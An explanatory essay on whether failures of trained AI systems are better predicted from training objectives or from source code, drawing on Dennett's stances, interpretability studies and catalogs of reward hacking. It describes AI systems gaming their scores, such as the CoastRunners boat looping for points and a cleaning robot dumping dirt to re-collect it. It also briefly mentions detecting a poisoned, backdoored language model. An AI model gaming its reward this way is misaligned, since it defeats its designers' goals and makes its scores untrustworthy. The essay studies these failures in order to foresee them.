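# Predicting failures from a training objective and from source code

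## What is being compared, and what counts as predicting a failure?

A failure is behavior by a running system that its designers did not want. For most of the history of computing, engineers tried to foresee failures by reasoning from the source code, which somebody had written line by line. Nobody writes a machine learning system that way. People choose a score and a training environment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until the score is high. Engineers can try to predict how such a system will fail by asking which behavior would raise the score and whether anyone wanted that behavior.

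Philosophers call predicting a thing's behavior from its construction the design stance, and predicting it from its goals the intentional stance. Which stance is better for predicting failures is an open question, and the answer may well depend on which failures one wants to predict.

### Two ways of making a system

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the two kinds of system Software 1.0 and Software 2.0 in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. People write Software 1.0 as explicit instructions in a language such as Python or C++. For Software 2.0, they specify a goal for the program's behavior, such as winning at Go, and a rough skeleton of the program, and a computer searches for the details.

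The skeleton is usually a neural network, and the details are its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the network multiplies its inputs by to produce outputs. A new network starts with random weights and does nothing useful. Gradient descent, the standard search method, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the result, and by how much, then shifts every weight a little in the better direction. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss (a score on which lower is better), ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as w changes, and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, without anyone having to decide what a particular weight is for. Reinforcement learning adapts the idea to systems that act. The system tries something and receives a number, the reward, and the optimizer makes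 actions that led to high reward more likely.

The objective is the score that training pushes the system to improve, such as a reward function or a loss. The environment is everything the system acts on or is tested in during training. It includes simulators, tasks and the grader, which is the program, model or person that turns behavior into reward. The policy is the trained system, viewed as a rule that maps situations to actions.

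An engineer who works on hand-written software can read its source code, including the variable names, the comments and the way the code is divided into parts. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes the ideal, in which each unit of a program has clear boundaries and an expected behavior that the team knows at design time. With a trained system, she can inspect the objective, the environment, the training data and the weights. Much of this is also hand-written code, and she can find ordinary bugs in a simulator or a grader by reading it. But this code runs the process that produced the policy, which has no source file of its own.

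A defect is a mistake in source code that can make a program behave wrongly. It may go years without causing a failure because the input that would trigger it never arrives. "There is a bug in this file" and "this program will crash when the date is February 29" are therefore different predictions, and someone can be good at making one and bad at making the other. Some writers do not distinguish defects from failures. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems*, for example, defines a defect as a deviation from expected behavior.

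### Why weights do not work as source code

A trained network's weights can be read from disk, and together with the network's layout they determine the output for every input as strictly as a program does. Source code is useful because a person can often work out from it what the program will do on an input that nobody has run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard for networks, defining understanding as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The paper describes mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, as a considerable distance from most of its goals. Developers design the training process but almost never the mechanisms it produces. The obvious parts to study, such as single neurons,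 often seem to respond to several unrelated things. One small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) did it with a Fourier transform, a method from wave mathematics that no person would choose for the task, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Experiments from late 2026 help show where the difficulty lies. They followed a finding at MIT that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, can work on the raw weights of small networks as if they were text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. In one reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in the car's policy, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

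Where the weights came from matters a good deal. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined a network that Astra had written directly, without any training, to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two language models translated the network back into ordinary Python without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the team tried. A network trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, used nearly all its weights, most of them small. When the team trained networks on three new games of its own design, Astra could recover where things sit on the board but mostly missed how the games work. The team also gave Astra the weights of language models, some of which had been through training meant to corrupt them. In all 10 runs, Astra picked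 out a model poisoned during its original training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behavior.

A good reader can recover a program from a file full of numbers if the numbers began as a program, so the numerical format is not in itself the obstacle. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found the same divide on a larger scale, with 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra, which could write analysis programs but run a network at most 50 times, solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone settle the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training, and 228 of those also depended on how the network behaves with real data that Astra did not have. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from missing data, and someone reading a hand-written program for sorting photographs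 would lack the same kind of information.

A reader can also fill the gap with guesses. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. The model did accurate arithmetic on the outer layers, then guessed at their meaning based on famous datasets. It described a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. Larger networks are harder to read, at least for a reader without tools. Liu and Yang found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did less well at 3,457 (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, 2026).

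Specialists disagree about how long this will last. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. But Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for the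 task.

Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to derive what the whole network will do next. Also, the trained weights do not exist before training starts, so anyone forecasting at that stage has to rely on the objective and the environment, and perhaps on how earlier systems turned out.

### Four things a prediction can get right

"It will fail" is hardly a prediction, since nearly everything does eventually. A useful one gets at least one of these right:

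- the kind of failure, such as "the robot will collect the same dirt twice";
- the triggering input, meaning a situation described closely enough that someone else can reproduce the failure;
- the rate, or how often the failure happens in some stated pattern of use;
- the time of appearance, which for a trained system may be a step in its training and for software a release or a number of hours in service.

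Someone can make one of these kinds of prediction without being able to make the others. An insurer can know the rate of house fires in a city without knowing which house will burn next. A tester who feeds random files to a program may find one that crashes it without having any theory of what was wrong. Astra could tell that something was wrong with the poisoned language model but could not identify the behavior or the input that triggers it. If we ask whether objectives or source code predict failures "better" without saying what is being predicted, people may talk past each other.

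### Keeping score

Suppose a company carries out 1,000 training runs in a year, and 50 of them end in reward hacking, which means the system gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Before the runs start, an engineer studies the objectives and flags 200 runs as risky. A colleague flags 800 at random. Both catch 40 of the 50 bad runs, which is the average result of flagging 800 runs at random.

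| | Runs flagged | Hits, out of 50 bad runs | False alarms, out of 950 clean runs | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 200 | 40 (80%) | 160 (17%) | 20% |
| Lottery | 800 | 40 (80%) | 760 (80%) | 5% |

The base rate, the share of all runs that go wrong, is 5%. Runs that the engineer flags go wrong at four times that rate, so her flags are informative. The lottery's flags are right only as often as the base rate, so they add no information. But a list of forty correctly predicted failures would look the same from either source, because it omits how many predictions were made in all and how many chances they had to be wrong. Catalogs of failures tend to omit these numbers too, because people write up runs that went wrong but seldom write up runs where the same reasoning predicted trouble and none came.

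Hindsight makes both methods look better than they are. It is easy to see that an objective rewarded an exploit after a robot has used it, or that a line of code was faulty after the program has crashed. Only a prediction recorded before the outcome shows that the reasoning could have picked out this failure from all the others that seemed equally possible at the time. The prediction also has to be specific enough to be wrong. "The system will find some way to game its score" is very likely to be true, but it doesn't help anyone fix the score.

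How to check a prediction depends on its target. A predicted triggering input is easy to check by running the system on it. Checking a rate requires counting failures over many uses, and checking a kind of failure requires someone to judge whether what happened matches what the forecaster wrote down. For time of appearance, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is a good model. It describes an attempt to forecast when language models in training would start to cheat on coding problems, and defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts are hacks. Identical set-ups can reach onset at different times, so the researchers predicted a distribution and compared its median with the median of real runs that the forecasting tool had not been given. The typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onset was 0.85,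 where 1 would mean that all the set-ups were ranked in the right order. An error of 11.3% is hard to judge without a baseline. The paper provides one, a forecast from five actual runs of the same set-up, which had an error of 23.5%.

### One cleaning robot, built twice

A toy case shows what each method has to work with. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* contains a complete controller for a vacuum-cleaning robot in a world of two squares, A and B. In plain words it runs:

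1. If this square is dirty, suck.
2. Otherwise, if this is square A, move right.
3. Otherwise, if this is square B, move left.

An engineer can find a failure here without running the robot. No rule tells the robot to stop, so once both squares are clean it will move back and forth between them forever. She therefore knows the kind of failure and exactly what triggers it, and she can also work out when it begins. If both squares start dirty and stay clean afterwards, the robot sucks, moves and sucks again, and the remaining 997 of its 1,000 actions are wasted. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, and the chapter points out that the behavior is harmless until movement is penalized. She can also see that if someone adds a square C, no rule covers what to do when it is clean, so the robot will stay there and do nothing.

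She can't tell from the code how often some failures will happen or how much they will waste. If the dirt sensor sticks on "dirty", the code guarantees that the robot will suck at one spot until the battery dies, but she would need data on the sensors to know how often they stick. She also can't tell from three rules how much of the day a real floor stays clean, which determines how much electricity the robot wastes by shuttling.

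Now suppose that nobody writes rules. The team puts a robot in a simulated office and trains it with "dirt collected per hour" as the objective. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the first edition of the same chapter, warned that a clever agent scored this way would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the later edition, the robot dumps what it has collected and starts again. To use invented figures, suppose 200 grams of dirt fall in the office each hour, so a robot that only cleans up this dirt scores at most 200 an hour. If its bin holds 500 grams and it can empty the bin on the floor and refill it in six minutes, it can score 5,000 an hour by repeating this.

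That is a prediction about the kind of failure, and it requires knowledge of the environment but not of the weights. In the textbook's two-square world, the robot can only suck, move left or move right. It cannot put dirt back, so the same objective would not cause this failure. The prediction also depends on how the objective is worded. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered a robot rewarded for an office free of messes. Its likely cheats are different, such as disabling its own vision or covering messes with something opaque. They also predicted that a robot with a narrow task would knock over a vase if that made it faster. But they doubted that a designer could list every breakable thing in a real building, so the prediction is only that the robot will damage something.

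The engineer can learn much less about the other three targets from the objective. A perfect maximizer would dump and re-collect dirt all day, but an actual policy may never do so. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior the robot tries, so if the robot never empties its bin by accident during training, the habit cannot develop. The engineer cannot predict the training step at which the habit will appear, or whether the finished robot will dump dirt in every room or only in rooms like those it trained in. She also cannot tell from the objective whether the policy responds to dirt or to the dark patches that accompanied dirt in the simulator.

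The toy example makes predicting failures from source code easier than it would be in practice. Nobody can keep a large program in mind the way they can keep three rules, and a hand-written robot for a real office would probably need a trained component just to recognize dirt.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could largely settle the dispute over whether a hand-built AI would be easier to predict than a trained one by building many systems twice, once by hand and once by training. One group of engineers would get the source code, and another would get the objective and the environment. Both would write down their predictions, with rates and dates, and the researchers would then run the systems and count hits and false alarms. No published study appears to have done this.

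The available evidence comes from catalogs of reward hacking, a few forecasts made before training, decades of research on software defects, and automated searches for inputs that make a system fail. These sources cover different systems and count different things. A study that ranks source files by their likely number of bugs and a forecast that a robot will dump its dirt can both be right, but there is no common unit for measuring which prediction was better.

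## How does one predict a system from its goals instead of its workings?

An engineer can predict that a cleaning robot will dump its dirt and collect it again without knowing how the robot works inside, by treating it as if it were trying to collect as much dirt as possible. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained when this method works and when it fails. Using a chess-playing computer as his main example, he compared three strategies, or stances, that an opponent could use to predict its next move.

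### Three stances toward a chess computer

The physical stance bases predictions on the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. The opponent would trace energy through the circuits until the computer printed its move. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but that there would be too many variables for anyone to do it in practice.

The design stance uses knowledge of the machine's design and assumes that every part does its job. An opponent who has the program can follow its instructions and work out the reply to any move. She can also choose the level of detail, treating "list the legal moves" as a single step or following every multiplication inside it, or every transistor.

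An opponent who takes the intentional stance toward a computer assumes that it will do the most sensible thing, given certain goals and information. She doesn't need to know its program or settle whether a computer can really want anything. Dennett argued that her calculation is the same whether she speaks of the machine's desires or its "goal-specifications".

Dennett wanted the third stance because the other two had stopped being practical. He wrote that the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design, although those designers had every line of the code. He gave no measurements, but the claim is easy to believe. Source code can determine exactly what a program will do and still be of little use to someone predicting it by hand. If a program examines ten thousand positions before each move, a person following its instructions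 has to examine them too, and modern engines examine vastly more.

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, describe choosing between stances as trading accuracy for efficiency. A forecaster moves from physics to design, and from design to goals, because each step makes prediction easier. When her predictions turn out wrong, she goes back a step. Dennett also thought the right stance depends on one's job. He recommended the intentional stance for playing against a computer, the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing it.

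### Working out a move

To predict from the intentional stance, Dennett's forecaster asks which action would be most rational, given the system's goals, constraints and information. In a simple example, a chess computer is playing White and it is White's turn. The board's columns are lettered a to h, and its rows are numbered 1 to 8. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on c3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

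1. Goals: checkmate comes first, and winning valuable pieces is a means to it.
2. Constraints: the rules of chess allow White 28 different moves here.
3. Information: the computer has the location of every piece and can look at least one move ahead.
4. Best action: the rook goes from e1 to e8 and attacks the black king along the back row. The king's own pawns block its way forward, and the rook covers the squares on either side of it. The queen can neither take the rook nor get in between, so this is checkmate.

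The forecaster predicts the rook move, which wins immediately, and rules out the other 27 moves. One of those is White's knight taking the black queen. If the designers had instead scored the program on the value of the pieces it captures, the forecaster would predict that it takes the queen and passes up the win. She can predict this failure without having seen the program play, and an engineer reasons the same way about a training objective.

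Few positions have such an obvious best move. In a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves. That would leave about three of the 28, so knowing the goal narrows the choice considerably but does not identify the move. The forecaster may still predict the wrong one because several moves are equally good, because she is wrong about what information the computer has, or because she is worse at chess than the computer.

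### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has pointed out that a player facing a much stronger opponent can predict with some confidence that she will lose, even though she can't predict all her opponent's moves. If she could predict them all, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong.

Chess ratings show how precise such a forecast can be. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%. The formula contains nothing about how to play chess, yet it predicts an average score that anyone can check over many games.

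The same reasoning applies to failures. An engineer can predict that a capable system will get a high score without predicting how. If the system can easily score high without doing what its designers want, she can add that the result will probably disappoint them. This forecast depends on the system being good enough to find a loophole. A beginner who badly wants to beat a grandmaster will still lose, so a forecast based only on the beginner's goal would be wrong.

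### What each stance cannot see

Suppose the chess program has a bug. The loop that lists the rook's moves stops after six squares, and the move from e1 to e8 is seven squares long. The program will never consider the checkmate, so it will probably take the queen instead.

A forecaster who uses the intentional stance wrongly predicts the checkmate. She could not have foreseen this error from the goals, the rules or the position. Intentional predictions assume that the design is optimal, so they fail wherever it has a flaw, a weakness Dennett acknowledged.

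An engineer who reads the loop line by line will see the bug and can describe the positions that trigger it. But if she treats "list the legal moves" as a single step that works correctly, she will miss it too. Someone using the design stance can find a defect only by looking inside the part that contains it.

To recognize the short loop as a mistake, she also has to know that the programmer meant the rook to cross the whole board. Vermaas and colleagues argue that Dennett's design stance is two stances, one that considers only what the parts are for and an "intentional designer stance" that also considers the designer's goals and beliefs. Variable names and comments are evidence of those goals and beliefs. Someone who looks for defects in source code is therefore often applying the intentional stance to the programmer.

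Neither the goals nor the code will reveal that a flood is about to reach the computer. Design-stance predictions assume that nothing breaks, and Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. (He made an exception for products that manufacturers design to fail after a certain time.)

Prediction from goals therefore works well for one type of failure, in which a system competently pursues something its designers did not want, as the dirt-dumping robot does. The method cannot predict that a robot will get stuck under a sofa, because getting stuck serves no goal that anyone would think to attribute to the robot.

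Dennett said that the intentional stance should be useful when we have reason to expect good design and doubt that we can predict a system from its design or physics. In his example, if we found creatures on a distant planet that natural selection had shaped, we could work out what they needed to survive and reproduce, and predict that they would usually act accordingly. Training shapes a policy in a similar way, by repeatedly favoring whatever raises the score. The assumption of good design is therefore weak at the start of training and grows stronger as training continues. If so, predictions from the objective should improve as systems become more capable, at least for failures that raise the score.

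### What about systems that are not rational?

People are a difficult case for Dennett, because they often reason badly and we often predict them anyway. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised this objection in the early 1980s in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011). If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have made an arithmetic error, or forgotten an asteroid he could see through the window. We explain such mistakes by what people believe and how they reason, and this doesn't seem paradoxical, even though a perfectly rational system could not make them.

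Stich found two replies in Dennett's work and called one the hard line. On this view, when a person turns out to be irrational, talk of beliefs and desires stops making sense, and the forecaster has to go back to the design stance. Dennett did write that lapses are in principle beyond the scope of intentional explanation. He regarded a prediction like "he'll forget about your knight once you move the queen" as a loose generalization from experience. If somebody made it rigorous, it would become a prediction from the design or the physics.

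The soft line keeps the beliefs and desires but drops the assumption of perfect rationality. The forecaster describes a reasoner with particular limits on its memory or logic, then observes the system to find which limits fit. Dennett was wary of this too, and compared it to a rule that a game of chess may contain a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that people correct their predictions with lessons from experience, but he insisted that the predictions still rest on an assumption of rationality. In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Dennett has the forecaster start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. He leaves the hardest cases of irrationality for another occasion.

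The soft line seems better for predicting failures. An engineer who knows that a chess program looks only two moves ahead can predict that it will fall into traps three moves deep. She still reasons from its goal and adds a fact about its design. Under the hard line, she would have to stop reasoning from the goal as soon as she learned about the limit.

*Real Patterns* further defends this approach by explaining how a description can be correct in general and wrong in many details. Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black squares, but random noise has flipped some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. Ten bits can identify any of the 900 positions, so the list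 takes about 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the data. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer shortens the message.

A goal can be a real pattern in the same sense. "It plays to win" summarizes thousands of chess moves, and the summary is still useful if some of them are blunders. Dennett adds that we often don't care which dots are wrong, only that about a quarter of them are. But an engineer who wants to prevent failures may care a great deal which moves are blunders, because they are part of the noise the pattern leaves out. She might be able to estimate their rate from past behavior, but she can't identify the inputs that trigger them from the pattern alone.

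Stich thought that we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place, comparing them with ourselves rather than with an ideal of rationality. That would explain why ordinary arithmetic mistakes are easy to understand and bizarre ones are not. If he is right, neural networks should be especially hard to predict when they fail. There is little reason to expect the network that did clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform to make mistakes where a person would.

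He also criticized the argument from natural selection. Selection favors whatever helps an animal survive, and false beliefs sometimes do. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will be wrong about most of those foods, but it may live longer. Training likewise favors whatever raised the score in the training environment, which may include crude shortcuts and false assumptions. It may also produce goal misgeneralization, in which the system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

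### Scoring goals against mechanisms

Dennett left the forecaster to judge which stance works best on a given system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that judgment into a calculation. They call a system an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes, and a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs. We can describe any system both ways. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is much simpler to describe by its goal of winning than by its rule, which would be a huge list of weights.

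The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let G be the probability that the goal-based hypotheses, taken together, gave to the behavior we observed, and let D be the same for the device hypotheses. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D).

G and D are both weighted averages. G is the sum of w · P(behavior | goal) over all the goals on the list, where w is a goal's prior weight, and D is the corresponding sum over rules.

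In an invented example, a robot makes ten moves across a room, each in one of four directions. The goal hypothesis is that it is heading for its charger and, at each step, makes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 0.1/3. The device hypothesis is that it follows a rule, going straight until something blocks it and then turning right, with the same error probabilities. All ten moves are the best ones for reaching the charger, and eight also fit the rule.

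- G = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349
- D = 0.9^8 × (0.1/3)^2 ≈ 0.00048
- P(agent | behavior) ≈ 0.9986

Each move that breaks the rule but serves the goal multiplies the odds in favor of the goal by 27, so two such moves raise even odds to 729 to 1. If all ten moves had fitted both hypotheses equally well, the probability that the system was pursuing the goal would have stayed at 50%.

Orseau and colleagues tested the full version on a triangle that moves through a small maze containing four colored balloons. The agent side had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device side had about 10^14 possible rules, each specifying a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of G and D for several paths, so a lower number means a better fit.

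| What the triangle did | Fit of device rules | Fit of goals | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of a goal. The third path included wasted steps, but reaching its balloon at all was hard enough to outweigh them. A goal can therefore be the better description even if the system pursues it clumsily, which partly answers Stich.

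The result also depends heavily on which hypotheses are considered. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. With a single fixed goal, the agent side scored 92.14, worse than the device side's 64.49 because lower scores are better. When the researchers allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent side scored 30.30 and beat the device side. A system can therefore look like a mechanism because nobody has thought of the right goal.

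The method does not compare goals with source code. Its device rules are guesses based on behavior, and the researchers deliberately left out the design stance. It does test prediction, because the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of each move given the earlier ones, but the test is limited because all of those moves take place in the same maze.

### How goal-directed are language models?

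Predicting from goals requires the system to put its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models do this. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model can score 1 by doing its limited best, and a strong one can score much lower.

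In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had random error. To estimate R*, the team first asked the model only to find the height of a single block and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated a builder that made the same mistakes but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In an invented example, random choice gives a tower of 15 centimeters, the simulated builder gets 17 and the model gets 16.5. The model gains 1.5 centimeters over random choice and the simulated builder gains 2, so the model's score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

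The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on this task, although the best two fell short by a margin small enough to be chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

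A forecaster who assumed that these models would do their best would have missed this failure. She could have allowed for it if she had known their scores, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Forecasters might therefore use a model's score to estimate how far it will fall short of perfect rationality. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

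A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks goals. The researchers measured only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals well.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a different kind of departure from the stated goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key.

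Someone who knew only the stated goal would have predicted that the model would ignore the key. Any failed prediction can be explained afterwards by adding another goal, such as collecting keys, so the added goal needs to be tested on a new case. The team also ran the model in a maze with two equally short routes and a key on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, which fits an attraction to keys. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key, but with 100 pairs of runs a gap that small could easily be chance.

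Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some of its wrong turns may have been sensible moves based on wrong information. Dennett's method allows for misinformation, but a forecaster has to know what the misinformation is, and in this case finding out required looking at the model's workings.

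### Will the prediction hold in new circumstances?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that arguments that AI could cause human extinction are about what a system will do in circumstances unlike any we have observed. Even if the intentional stance has predicted the system's behavior well so far, none of that behavior involved extinction, so past success alone is not a reason to trust a prediction that the system will cause it. Shah thought the argument needed further support, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends in earlier systems, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

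jbkjr, who wrote the post, replied that we can require a goal-based description to work in new situations as well as familiar ones. But jbkjr accepted that this takes further assumptions about how the system thinks and what its training favors, and Shah agreed. So both thought a forecaster needs to know something about a system's workings before she can trust a goal to predict its behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

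Suppose that all ten of the robot's moves had fitted both the goal of reaching its charger and the rule about turning right. As long as the robot kept taking the same route, watching it for longer would not show which hypothesis was correct. But if someone moved the charger to the opposite wall, the robot would go to the new spot if it had the goal and to the old spot if it followed the rule. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are general limits to what an observer can learn about a system's goals from its behavior. These limits depend on how far the system's internal model of the world differs from the real one, and on how far conditions have changed.

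An engineer can sometimes run the test by moving the charger and watching what happens. Before training, she can only assume that the policy will pursue the objective.

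## What do catalogs of reward hacking show about foresight?

Even if a policy pursues its objective, an engineer still has to work out how it could score highly without giving the designers what they want. AI researchers have been collecting examples of this for years, and their collections are a good place to look for foreseeable failures.

### How a proxy comes apart from the goal

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something that usually goes along with it. Proxies can fail outside AI too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, mentions a captive dolphin in Mississippi that got fish for bringing trash to its handler. It stowed trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. Rewarding each piece works only as long as the dolphin brings in trash as it finds it, because tearing trash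 into pieces earns more fish without making the water any cleaner.

Training likewise strengthens whatever scores higher, whether the extra points come from collecting trash or from tearing it. The score and true performance may also improve together for a long time. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which true performance rose at first and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy score kept climbing, so the score alone would not have revealed the collapse.

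Their paper gives the first formal definition of the problem. Write J_proxy(π) for the average total score that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) for what it would earn if the designers could score exactly what they want. The proxy is hackable if the system could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the result worse.

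Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

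The safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The first scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 a day against 0.5, but is worth less to the owner, 0.6 against 1.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, if a system can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score and so is useless for training. This is because total reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing. Unless the two sets of weights give the same ranking for every possible trade, some small change in behavior will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well.

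This definition is too broad to be much use to a forecaster. An objective is hackable if a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. Nearly every objective that anyone writes meets that condition, so calling one hackable is like flagging all 1,000 training runs as risky. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a test that more proxies can pass. They call a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than a base policy. In their traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving, and average speed is a proxy for short commutes. This test is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but applying it requires knowing what the maximizing policy would do, which is what she is trying to predict.

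### The boat race

In the best-known case of reward hacking, she could have worked that out. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The team assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the system found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

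Invented numbers show the calculation that would have predicted this. Suppose a race lasts at most T = 120 seconds, and a boat that completes the course collects F = 2,000 points, including any bonus for finishing, and can then earn nothing more. Reaching the lagoon takes a = 24 seconds. Each loop there takes t = 6 seconds and earns p = 150 points, 50 for each target. Looping pays if

p × (T − a) / t > F.

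The boat has time for 16 loops, which earn 2,400 points, 20% more than racing. If the targets took 8 seconds to reappear, the boat would manage only 12 loops and 1,800 points, and an optimizer should prefer to race. The designers could also make racing score higher by adding more than 400 points to the finishing bonus. But if someone later extended the time limit to 180 seconds, looping would earn 3,900 points, and the extra bonus would have to exceed 1,900.

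The engineer could suspect this failure from the scoring rule alone, because it gives no points for progress. To predict it, she needs to know the map, the time limit and that targets reappear, which she could learn by playing the game for an afternoon. She also has to assume that the agent will come across the lagoon during training. She can then predict the kind of failure, where on the map it will happen and roughly what the agent will score. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have done this calculation beforehand.

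### Two collections of surprises

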